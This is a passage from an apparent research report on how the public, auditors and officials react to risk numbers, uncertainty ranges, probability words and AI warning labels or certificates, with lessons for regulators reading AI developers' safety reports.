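An AI developer's safety analysis could have the same strengths and weaknesses. Drawing up a fault tree may show that one filter provides most of the protection, or that two safeguards depend on the same model, even if the final "one in a million" estimate is unreliable. A regulator could insist on seeing the tree as well as the final number.

### Numeric ranges and vague caveats

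Other institutions besides the AEC and NRC have feared that dwelling on uncertainty would make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. None of the experiments concerned AI.

In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One version of the unemployment text put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added only that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Readers rated their trust on a seven-point scale. The table gives the averages across the three topics.

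| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague caveat reduced trust in the number by one point and trust in the report's writers by about a third of a point. The range made readers see the number as less certain. Their trust in the number fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and their trust in the writers did not fall.

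When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague caveat. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The fifth experiment surveyed 1,531 readers of a real article on unemployment on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly affect trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist.

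Small differences in notation may affect trust. In one experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" and "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" gave the same interval, but only the first reduced trust in the number. In a later experiment on migration, neither format reduced trust significantly. Readers of the online texts did not notice that words such as "estimated" and "around" implied any uncertainty, so these words were no substitute for a range.

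Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26. The caveat also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on trust in them. The effects on trust in the number varied little between countries, though the range lowered it more in South Korea.

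They then tested whether people are more forgiving of uncertainty in forecasts. In a British study with 2,309 participants, some read about current daily deaths and others about deaths expected the following week. Giving a range had no significant effect on trust in either case, while a vague caveat reduced trust in the number but not in its source. They did not find that admitting uncertainty increased trust in any of their experiments.

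Given these results, a developer would probably lose little trust by publishing an interval with its estimate, as in "0.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.87%". Writing "results may vary" instead would lose more trust and tell readers less. But the experiments did not compare rival sources, so a developer whose competitor publishes 0.3% without an interval could still look worse. The participants also judged figures from official or unnamed sources, whereas an AI company has an obvious interest in its own results.

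A small drop in trust can also be the wrong reaction. The hospital figure could have been twice as high as 17%, so readers arguably should have trusted it much less. In another of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, some readers saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Trust was slightly higher with narrower ranges and milder caveats than with the originals, but it was not lower with wider ranges and stronger caveats. This is distortion of the second kind, in which the evidence changes but trust hardly does. An AI developer that increased its test from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 might gain little trust from the narrower interval.

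One likely reason is that non-specialists had nothing to compare the range with. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, an earlier review, suggests that people may need context to make sense of the size of an uncertainty. A safety report could provide this context by showing the cut-off next to the interval. Readers with no training in statistics can see that 0.06% to 0.87% includes 0.5%, while 0.20% to 0.43% does not.

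Averages may also hide opposite reactions. Van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier research by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, in which a range signalled honesty and competence to some people and the reverse to others. The evidence is also mixed. Kerr and colleagues mention a study in which a range around a forecast of COVID-19 deaths reduced general trust in scientists. In the migration experiment, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to its uncertainty. By contrast, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025) that reactions to uncertainty depend on whether the evidence fits what people already believe. That could matter for AI, since many readers of safety reports have strong opinions about the companies.

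False certainty can do more damage to trust later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a randomised trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines and concludes that confident announcements can help at first but do damage in the long run if the confidence was unwarranted. The NRC had much the same experience with its "one in five billion" figure.

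### Words, numbers and blame

A developer can avoid choosing an interval by calling a danger "unlikely". Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, studied how such words affect an adviser's reputation. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser gave either a low or a high chance that it would rise substantially, in words or numbers. Participants then learned whether it had, and rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future.

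In both experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, the better format depended on the outcome.

| Forecast | What happened | More credible format |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance of a rise | The stock rose | Number |
| Low chance of a rise | The stock fell | Word |
| High chance of a rise | Either | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel think people hear "unlikely" as advice against buying, whereas "a 20% chance" points less clearly in either direction. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* describes the same property. Someone who completes the sentence "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because…" will think of reasons why there won't be one. "Unlikely" is therefore more reassuring than the number it stands for. People also give it more of the credit if all goes well and more of the blame if it doesn't.

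If regulators judged AI developers' forecasts by outcomes, they would give developers an incentive to be vague. An event with a 20% chance has an 80% chance of not happening, so a company that calls it "unlikely" will usually gain credibility by using the word. For rarer disasters, it will gain credibility almost every time.

Words also make forecasts hard to check. In the second experiment, the percentages that participants chose as the best match for "unlikely" averaged 48% and varied widely. Some may have misunderstood the question, but a regulator should not rely on a word that readers interpret so differently. The participants were members of the public reading about an imaginary investment, so officials who handle probabilities at work, such as those in national security, may react differently.

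### Strength of knowledge

Even a precise number with a proper interval can rest on poor assumptions. Flage and Aven (2009), in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, argue that readers should always see a probability together with its basis, because the background knowledge behind it can hide uncertainties. For example, one evaluator might give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads, having seen thousands of tosses, while another gives a 50% chance that a stranger will win a chess match. Although the two numbers are the same, one more piece of information could completely change the chess forecast.

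Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk scientist, and his colleagues therefore recommend adding a judgement of the strength of knowledge. Under the criteria he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and scientists understand the process well enough to predict it. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails. For the running example, a report might read:

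"We found 3 harmful answers in 1,000 (95% interval 0.06% to 0.87%). We know little about the rate among real users, because we wrote the prompts ourselves."

The rating applies to what the evaluators know, not to how well they worked. Wilson and colleagues explain that a careful assessment of a poorly understood risk should still get a "weak" rating, even though it might be better than a careless assessment based on plentiful data.

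Their proposed AI Risk Report Card puts these judgements on one page. In the example, a language model screening the CVs of Black and white men selected the less favoured group at 76% of the other group's rate on average, below the 80% that a legal rule of thumb requires. The card describes the harm as moderate and the sampling variation as minimal. But the evaluators had made strong assumptions about how employers use such systems, so the card lists their lack of knowledge as "high uncertainty" and rates the overall risk "very high". Someone who saw only this rating might think the model did extreme harm, but the rating reflects how little the evaluators knew. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card helps readers.

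Some evidence suggests that experts like strength-of-knowledge judgements. Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects for risk characterization approaches*, asked risk analysts which ways of describing a risk they considered most informative, trustworthy and justified. The analysts favoured statements that included uncertainty and the strength of knowledge over bare probabilities. But writing such statements is part of an analyst's job, and preferring a format does not show that it improves decisions. For risk matrices, people's preferences were a poor guide to which matrix they understood best.

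A more direct test comes from public health, where reviewers grade the quality of medical evidence. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how much eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. The infection rates were the same in every version, but the label for the quality of the evidence varied. In the first trial, trust in the information averaged 4.74 out of 7 with a "high" label and 4.11 with a "low" one. People who saw the "low" label also thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it.

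The second trial included a group who saw no label. They trusted the information about as much as people who saw a "high" label, and more than people who saw a "low" one. Readers thus assumed that the evidence was good unless told otherwise. Trust followed the stated quality of the evidence, which is a better result for calibrated trust than the experiments with ranges produced. The results also suggest that voluntary labels would fail, because developers would lose trust by admitting that their evidence is weak and gain little by saying that it is strong.

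A regulator could require a strength-of-knowledge rating, but someone would still have to assign it. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate on how well such ratings work in broad national risk reports, where one rating has to cover many expert opinions. The same difficulty arises in AI safety reports, and a developer that rates its own knowledge also has a reason to rate it highly. An outside evaluator could assign the rating instead, using published criteria and giving a reason for each judgement.

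## How auditors and officials respond to quantified evidence

Most participants in the experiments on ranges and caveats were members of the public. Officials and auditors regularly read estimates at work, and they may have to defend their decisions to a superior, an inspector or a court. That experience could make them less easily impressed by a number, or it could give them bad habits. Experiments with military officers, auditors and civil servants offer some evidence for both.

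### Three versions of the illusion of rigour

American intelligence agencies have long preferred to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. Defenders of this practice often argue that a percentage would make a subjective judgement look more rigorous than it is. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this argument on 407 national security professionals and 3,017 paid online participants. Most of the professionals were US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

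The researchers turned the argument into three predictions, none of which came true.

| If numbers create an illusion of rigour, they should | What happened |
|---|---|
| Raise support for a proposed action | Support fell or hardly changed |
| Make good odds look better and bad odds look worse | Support did not rise even when the odds were good |
| Make people less willing to wait for more information | People were more willing to wait |

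Participants read about a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. They rated their support for each action, and for waiting for more information, on a scale from 1 to 7. They were randomly assigned to see the chances in words or as percentages. In the middle version of the rescue, for example, analysts either thought it "likely" that the hostages were at a certain compound or put the chance at 65%. In other versions, the chance was higher (80%) or lower (50%).

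The table shows how much average support changed when percentages replaced words. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Odds in the scenario | 208 professionals | 1,458 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | −0.10 | −0.39* |
| Middling | −0.39 | −0.75* |
| Good | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| All | −0.10 | −0.45* |

Another 199 professionals read only the middle version of the hostage rescue. Their support for the mission averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while their support for waiting averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Both gaps are nearly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

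These results are stronger evidence against an illusion of rigour than for a general increase in caution. Across all scenarios, the 208 professionals barely reacted to the format, and their data are hard to reconcile with a rise in support of more than about 0.2 points. The clear drop among the other 199 came from a single scenario, the same one in which percentages had reduced the first group's support most, by 0.92 points.

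Percentages may have lowered support for the rescue because they let readers calculate the overall chance of success. The text gave a 65% chance that the hostages were at the compound and, if they were, an 80% chance of getting them out alive. Multiplying the two gives 52%, only slightly better than even. Readers can't do the same calculation with "likely" and "very likely". Friedman and colleagues leave open whether participants thought harder about the risks or just disliked basing a decision on numbers. Confusion is a less likely explanation, because people who saw percentages felt slightly more confident in their decisions, though the difference was not significant.

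The two formats may also have conveyed different risks. The researchers translated "unlikely" as 35%, using a scale that divides 0 to 100% into seven equal bands. But in an earlier review of how people use such words, "unlikely" meant about 16%. Readers who understood the word that way would have thought the raid less dangerous to civilians than readers who saw "35%" did.

Both versions also included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A developer's safety report may omit such a warning, and a percentage could affect readers differently without it.

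The findings don't contradict quantification fixation, which appeared when one attribute was expressed as a number and a competing one was not. In these scenarios, all the chances were presented in the same format. An AI safety report with a numerical score and a verbal caveat mixes formats, so the reassuring result may not apply to it.

### Overconfidence in the people who supply the numbers

In a second experiment, the 208 professionals and 1,561 new online participants made their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether Syria's president would be dead or out of the country within six months. Some gave percentages, and others chose one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain".

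The researchers put all the answers on the same seven-step scale, then calculated Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared gap between an estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who gives a false statement a 90% chance of being true scores 0.81, and someone who gives it a 70% chance scores 0.49.

Professionals who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases. Among online participants, the gap was 11%. Other ways of translating the phrases into numbers reduced the professionals' gap to between 6% and 11%. Overconfidence accounted for the difference. The professionals' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they gave numbers and 19 when they used phrases.

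The weakest estimators caused most of the gap. Without the worst quarter of the professionals, it fell to 5%, and the better half showed no significant difference. Training may help. Friedman and colleagues cite research in which a one-hour session markedly reduced overconfidence among foreign policy analysts.

A safety estimate can therefore be overconfident before any regulator sees it. In the earlier example, an expert guessed that one harmful answer in 1,000 would lead to an attack. A regulator could ask how well that expert had done on questions with known answers. Asking for words instead of a number would be a mistake, because words hide differences that matter. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016), in *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, point out that the US intelligence guidelines of the time gave analysts no way to distinguish a risk of 1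 in 20 from one of 1 in 100.

### Numbers from someone with a stake in the decision

Unlike the analysts in the hostage scenario, an AI company has an obvious reason to exaggerate. *Quantification and Persuasion in Managerial Judgement* (Kadous, Koonce and Towry, 2005) models how numbers persuade when the presenter may be biased. A good quantified analysis makes its preparer seem more competent and a favourable outcome seem more plausible. But in some conditions it also encourages readers to criticise the details, which can cancel the benefit.

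The researchers tested the model on MBA students with work experience, who had to decide whether a company should postpone costly maintenance. According to Knowledge@Wharton's *It's All in the Numbers. Or Is It?*, they varied how subjective the proposal was and what its preparer stood to gain. In one version, the preparer was about to change jobs and would benefit from higher short-term profits. Numbers made a proposal more persuasive when the preparer shared the company's goals and the data were objective. If the preparer's interests conflicted with the company's, numbers were unlikely to help unless the preparer convinced readers that the data were objective. Towry said that numbers based on guesswork could be worse than none.

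In a similar study, *The role of incentives to manage earnings and quantification in auditors' evaluations*, Anderson, Kadous and Koonce gave 113 experienced auditors a manager's explanation for an unexpected change in revenue. They varied whether the explanation included numbers and whether the manager had a motive to distort earnings. They expected the auditors' reaction to numbers to depend on the manager's motive, but it did not.

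If the students' reactions are a guide, a developer would gain credibility by reporting "3 harmful answers in 1,000 logged tests" but could lose some by announcing a 3% chance of an attack when that figure rests on one expert's guess. Even so, criticism helps only if it addresses the right part of the analysis, and studies of financial auditors suggest it often doesn't.

### Which parts of an estimate auditors check

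Company accounts contain many estimates called fair values, the prices that assets would fetch if sold. When an asset rarely trades, the company calculates its fair value from assumptions about things like future revenue and interest rates. An auditor can easily check the arithmetic, but it is much harder to judge whether a revenue forecast is realistic.

In *Use of high quantification evidence in fair value audits*, Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017) asked auditors to plan the testing of a fair value estimate. They varied how much of the client's evidence was in numbers and how risky the client's control environment was. When both were high, auditors devoted a smaller share of their effort to testing the estimate's subjective assumptions.

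In an alert, a regulator reminded auditors to concentrate on the inputs that managers could most easily bias. The auditors planned more work overall, but the share planned for subjective inputs still stayed low. A lower share need not mean fewer hours, since going from 40 hours out of 100 to 45 out of 150 would reduce the share from 40% to 30%. Joe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that managers could use quantified evidence to distract auditors from the assumptions.

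Another experiment suggests why auditors neglect assumptions. In *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure*, Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney (2012) asked 49 audit managers from two of the four largest accounting firms to budget hours for 15 procedures in a fair-value audit. Some instructions were to check whether management's choices were appropriate, and others were to check whether they were not appropriate. Each manager planned once under strong pressure to save time and once under weak pressure.

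Managers budgeted an average of 26 hours with the positive wording and strong pressure, but 42 hours, or 58% more, with the negative wording and weak pressure. The wording mattered about three times as much for procedures whose quality a supervisor would find hard to verify later, such as judging assumptions, as for those that are easier to verify, such as recalculating a figure. Recalculation leaves a clear record and little room for discretion. Nobody can easily say how many hours are enough to judge an assumption, so the wording has more influence there.

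The managers didn't realise how the wording affected them. Of the 49 managers, 27 said it would make no difference to their plans, but they showed the same pattern as everyone else. Of the other 22, twice as many predicted the wrong direction for the effect as the right one. The managers also thought the remaining risk of a serious error was about the same under all conditions, even though their budgets differed so much.

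Expertise may help auditors scrutinize estimates. *Management Engaged vs. Employed Valuation Specialist* compared auditors with more and less experience with fair values. When the client had hired an outside valuation firm, the more experienced auditors planned a higher proportion of procedures that evaluated the estimate instead of just confirming it. But the study could not assign expertise at random, so other differences between the auditors may have contributed.

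### When auditors discount a caveat

Auditors often ask valuation specialists in their own firms for help, and the specialists may attach a caveat to an otherwise favourable conclusion. In *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, Griffith (2014) tested whether such caveats work. The participants were 78 senior auditors who had an average of 3.7 years' experience and came from three of the four largest accounting firms.

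Auditors reviewed an electronics company that valued its equity at $670 million. Below $590 million, the company might have had to report a loss. The estimate rested on five main assumptions. All were within a reasonable range, but four were towards the end that raised the value. Correcting any one of those four would have left the value above $590 million, but correcting three together could have pushed it below.

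About half the specialists' memos ended with a caveat that two of the assumptions were at the aggressive ends of their ranges. The other memos contained the same facts without the caveat. The auditors also rated the expertise and objectivity of whoever had prepared the estimate, and Griffith used those ratings to divide the auditors into two groups.

| Auditor's view of the preparer | Caveat | Estimate likely to be fair (0–10) | Recommended an adjustment |
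|---|---|---|---|
| Less credible | Yes | 4.55 | 55% |
| Less credible | No | 5.53 | 39% |
| More credible | No | 6.12 | 22% |
| More credible | Yes | 7.00 | 13% |

Auditors who trusted the preparer did not become more critical when they saw the caveat. All four groups rated management's bias at about 6 out of 10, so these auditors had noticed the problem, but they were less inclined to act on it.

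The experiment is weaker evidence about credibility than about the caveat, because Griffith assigned the caveat at random but relied on the auditors' own views of the preparer, which may reflect other attitudes. Among auditors with doubts about the preparer, the difference between 55% and 39% was not statistically significant. The caveat had a clearer effect on how much these auditors thought about the evidence. *When Do Auditors Use Specialists' Work to Improve Problem Representations* (Griffith, 2018) reports two experiments with a similar pattern, in which a specialist's warning about aggressive assumptions helped only when something else, such as high risk, motivated the auditor to use it.

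Auditors sometimes hesitate to act on their doubts for social reasons. After controlling for credibility, Griffith found that 43% of auditors recommended correcting an estimate prepared by an outside firm, compared with 22% for one prepared by the client's own staff, a difference that was only marginally significant. The auditors did not consider the outside firm's estimate less reasonable. Griffith suggests that they may find it easier to blame an outsider than to confront a client.

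Griffith (2019) interviewed 28 auditors for *Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* and found that they tended to make specialists' work conform to the audit team's existing view. Griffith concludes that auditors use specialists to create "comfort, but not insight". An AI regulator could do the same if its lawyers asked a technical team to sign off on a report from a developer the lawyers already trusted.

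### How auditors treat an uncertain range

Auditors take account of uncertainty. Griffin (2010), in *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions*, found that they were most likely to require a correction when an estimate was both subjective and imprecise. But they were less likely to require one for such an estimate if the company had published additional information about it. Auditors may therefore accept disclosure in place of correcting a doubtful figure.

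The size of the correction also tends to favour the company. The version of the study published in 2014 reports that auditors compare the company's figure with the nearest end of the reasonable range rather than the middle. Suppose an AI auditor thinks the true rate of harmful answers is between 0.5% and 0.9%, and the developer reports 0.3%. Correcting to the nearest end gives 0.5%, while correcting to the middle gives 0.7%, well above the 0.5% cut-off in the running example.

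A range can be more useful when readers have something to compare it with. Members of the public hardly reacted to the width of a range, possibly because they had no such comparison. Eilifsen et al. (2017), in *The Importance of Quantifying Uncertainty*, showed investors how far an estimate could move when its assumptions changed, and the size of error that the auditor considered important. Investors who saw both judged precise estimates significantly more reliable than imprecise ones. This supports printing the cut-off beside the interval in an AI safety report, although the investors were judging company accounts.

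### Framing effects among civil servants

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri studied staff at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development (DFID), which then ran British overseas aid. Dercon (2016) describes the British part as a survey with built-in random variation, completed by 1,147 civil servants (73% of those invited).

Banuri and colleagues studied staff at organisations explicitly committed to impartial, evidence-based decisions. The staff made different decisions when the researchers described outcomes as losses instead of gains. Their political leanings also affected how they interpreted evidence, which the researchers call their most striking result.

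A small group of DFID staff then answered the questions again in pairs after a short discussion. A World Bank brief reports that accuracy on the question about political bias improved by 12%. Discussion also eliminated the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. It made no real difference to the framing effect, probably because that question had no right answer for colleagues to point out.

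The framing result suggests that a committee might judge the same system differently when it is described as "99.7% safe" rather than "0.3% harmful", even after its members discuss the case. Showing them both versions would be a simple precaution. The evidence on political leanings suggests that officials who distrust AI companies may also read the same table differently from colleagues who admire them. But these experiments tested how officials made choices and interpreted data, not whether they believed a company's claim about its own product.

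### A possible explanation for the different reactions

Percentages made some officers want more information, while heavily quantified evidence led auditors to put less of their effort into the most doubtful assumptions. One explanation is that people question a bare probability but, when given a detailed calculation, focus on the parts that are easy to verify. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which compared the two kinds of evidence directly.

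A reader who doubts a bare "65%" has no calculation to check, so they naturally ask where the number came from or think about the other 35%. A valuation spreadsheet, however, may have hundreds of cells, and an auditor can spend days confirming that they add up. The work feels thorough and is easy to show to a supervisor. This fits Michael Power's argument that audits drift towards whatever auditors can check.

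The earlier estimate of a 3% yearly chance of an attack shows how this could happen with AI. An auditor could rerun all the prompts, confirm the 0.3% rate of harmful answers and recalculate the total without finding a mistake. But the auditor would have no log to inspect for the weakest part, the expert's guess about how often a harmful answer leads to an attack.

Checking assumptions one at a time can miss a large error, as in Griffith's valuation case. Suppose a risk estimate multiplies four factors, and the developer sets each at half its most plausible value. Each value might pass as reasonable, but the final estimate would be one-sixteenth of what it should be.

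Other differences between the studies could explain the results. The officers were deciding whether to risk lives, whereas the auditors were planning how to spend their time. The intelligence analysts had no stake in the mission, but a company benefits from a high valuation. A better test would give the same officials one AI risk estimate in words, as a bare percentage or with a full calculation. Researchers could record whether the officials accepted it, what else they asked for and which parts they examined.

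### From financial audits to AI audits

The audit findings are probably the most relevant to AI. Like the auditors in those studies, AI auditors review estimates from a company with a stake in the result, depend on specialists and have limited time. They must also choose between checking records and questioning assumptions.

But financial auditors have more to guide them. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, covers what counts as sufficient evidence, how to select items for testing and what to do when evidence seems unreliable. AI auditors have no standard as settled. A valuation may also eventually be compared with a market price, which shows whether it was too optimistic, while developers seldom learn what someone did with a harmful answer. AI auditors may therefore be even more tempted to check only the arithmetic. However, US rules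 have changed since many of these experiments. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, a single, stronger standard for auditing estimates replaced three older ones, so today's financial auditors may do better than those in the studies.

The national security results are harder to apply to AI regulators. The officers saw chances such as 35%, 65% and 80%, not 0.3% or one in a million. Also, the officers' caution in the hostage scenario meant not launching a raid. Under the EU AI Act, however, a model can go on the market without the AI Office's approval, so the office has to act to restrict it. An official who became less willing to act after reading a percentage might leave a dangerous model in use.

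Regulators could try a simple change to their review instructions, based on the audit experiments. Before checking any arithmetic, reviewers would identify the assumption that most affects the result and write down reasons why it might be wrong. The instructions would ask whether the developer's estimate is unreasonable, rather than whether it is reasonable. The audit managers' budgets suggest that this wording would lead reviewers to spend more time on assumptions, but only an experiment with AI auditors could show whether reviewers would find more errors.

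## What experiments on AI labels, cards and warnings show

Researchers have run many experiments on how people read AI safety information, but mostly with online volunteers rather than auditors. They usually asked whether participants trusted an AI system, whereas a regulator has to judge a developer's claim about one.

Several of these studies tried to reduce excessive trust, but lower trust isn't necessarily better calibrated. Suppose users rate their trust in a reliable chatbot and an unreliable one at 4 out of 5 each. A warning that lowers both ratings to 3 makes users more cautious but no better at telling the two apart, while one that lowers only the unreliable chatbot's rating to 2 helps them do so. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only if they vary the quality of the AI system or of the evidence about it.

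### Risk cards for health questions

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested warnings about language models on 500 American adults. The control group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a chatbot's answers to health questions. Four other groups first read a series of cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, and two of these four groups also read how language models work. Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

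People who read the cards trusted AI for health information less than the control group did, averaging 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no significant difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a language model. Confidence averaged 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, but the difference was not significant. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

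Zhou and colleagues think the cards correct miscalibrated trust. In the control group, people who knew least about AI trusted it most and felt most confident about when to use it. The cards brought less-informed people's trust closer to that of better-informed people. This is encouraging, but the study measured knowledge with only two quiz questions and did not measure whether participants accepted good answers and rejected bad ones. Cards that exaggerated the risks might have lowered trust just as much.

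### Banners and disclaimers

People may trust a system less after a warning and still follow its advice. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat. The table shows how much each banner changed the average response, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

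| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Trust in its performance | Belief that they were in the right | Intention to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning that it may agree with users who are wrong | −0.18* | −0.11* | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same warning, plus the harm this can do | −0.16* | −0.11* | −0.09 | −0.01 |

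Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but don't reliably reduce its influence. The contrast is not that clear, because trust in the chatbot's performance fell only slightly more than people's belief that they were in the right. The researchers had chosen 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, but the 95% intervals for the two warnings' effects on that belief include falls as large as 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect on influence that the study could not confirm.

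Participants had good reason to trust this chatbot less because it flattered everyone. The study could not show whether the same warning would also have reduced trust in a chatbot that gave balanced advice.

A disclaimer might raise trust by making a system seem honest. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short paragraphs of advice on finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in plain or bold type at the end or in a banner at the top. Placement did not significantly affect how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

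That measure is hard to interpret because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer. The highest average, for bold type, was only 3.40. The evidence for a "trap" comes from written comments, including one participant's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Todkar would need to find higher trust with a disclaimer than without one to show that disclaimers backfire, and the results don't include that comparison.

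### Seals, certificates and proofs

A certificate should be more informative than a generic warning because it can show that someone has examined the particular system. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) argued that a label could communicate the criteria of a credible audit to people with little time or knowledge, and pointed to the success of organic food labels.

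Early results were mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that described AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". People who read "trustworthy" judged specific scenarios no differently, but they rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

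Some later studies found clearer benefits for companies that use labels. According to Zhou and colleagues, Pfeuffer (2026) found that trustworthiness labels increased trust and willingness to use AI products, though the effects depended on how much people already knew about AI. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports that certification labels increase adoption by raising trust.

It is less clear that people distinguish strong assurance from weak. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no assurance, the second got one with a certificate from the testing body TÜV, and the third got one with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input. The fourth group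 got a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The three AI groups did not differ significantly in trust or in the amount they invested. People did feel they understood the verified adviser better than the one with no assurance, although a proof that a system behaves correctly does not necessarily explain how it works.

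Investment results affected trust much more than the certificate or the mathematical proof did. Participants then read that the adviser had either earned 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year, and their trust differed substantially depending on which they read. Participants who gave the certificate and the proof little weight were not necessarily wrong, even though investment results also depend on the market. The proof covered only whether the adviser followed its client's preferences, not whether it would make money, and the descriptions stated what the certificate and the proof did not guarantee.

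Using an AI system can also weaken the effect of its certificate. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a 2026 study by Wischnewski and others, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised trust and made people less vigilant, but both effects diminished once they had used the system. Rare failures are harder to learn about through use, because someone who tries a few dozen prompts will probably not see one.

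People who work with AI disagree about who should issue a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, most of them practitioners, prototype labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. Many wanted a central, independent authority but struggled to name a suitable one. Nearly half were concerned about bias, such as the risk of bribery, and some preferred open access to the labelling system so they could check the results themselves.

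The interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, but some did not know what green meant or how the overall score was calculated. One thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely makes things up, when it referred to how well the model copes with deliberately altered inputs. The interviews revealed misunderstandings that a simple trust rating would have missed, but they had no comparison group, so they can't show whether labels change trust.

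### When 100 people became a 100% risk

Numbers about AI can be just as easy to misread. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) studied ways to show AI estimates of how easily someone could work out who wrote an anonymous Reddit post. The estimate, k, is the number of people who fit the personal details in the post, so a smaller k means a greater risk. If the writer mentions being a woman in the United States, k is about 170 million. If she adds that she plays tennis, it falls to about 11 million.

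The researchers showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which a character sees such an estimate in one of five formats, and asked them to write what happened next. An estimate of k = 100 meant that 100 people fitted the description of the post's author, so a random guess would identify her 1% of the time. One participant thought it meant that the post would "100%" tie the author to her workplace, and another took it for the highest possible risk score.

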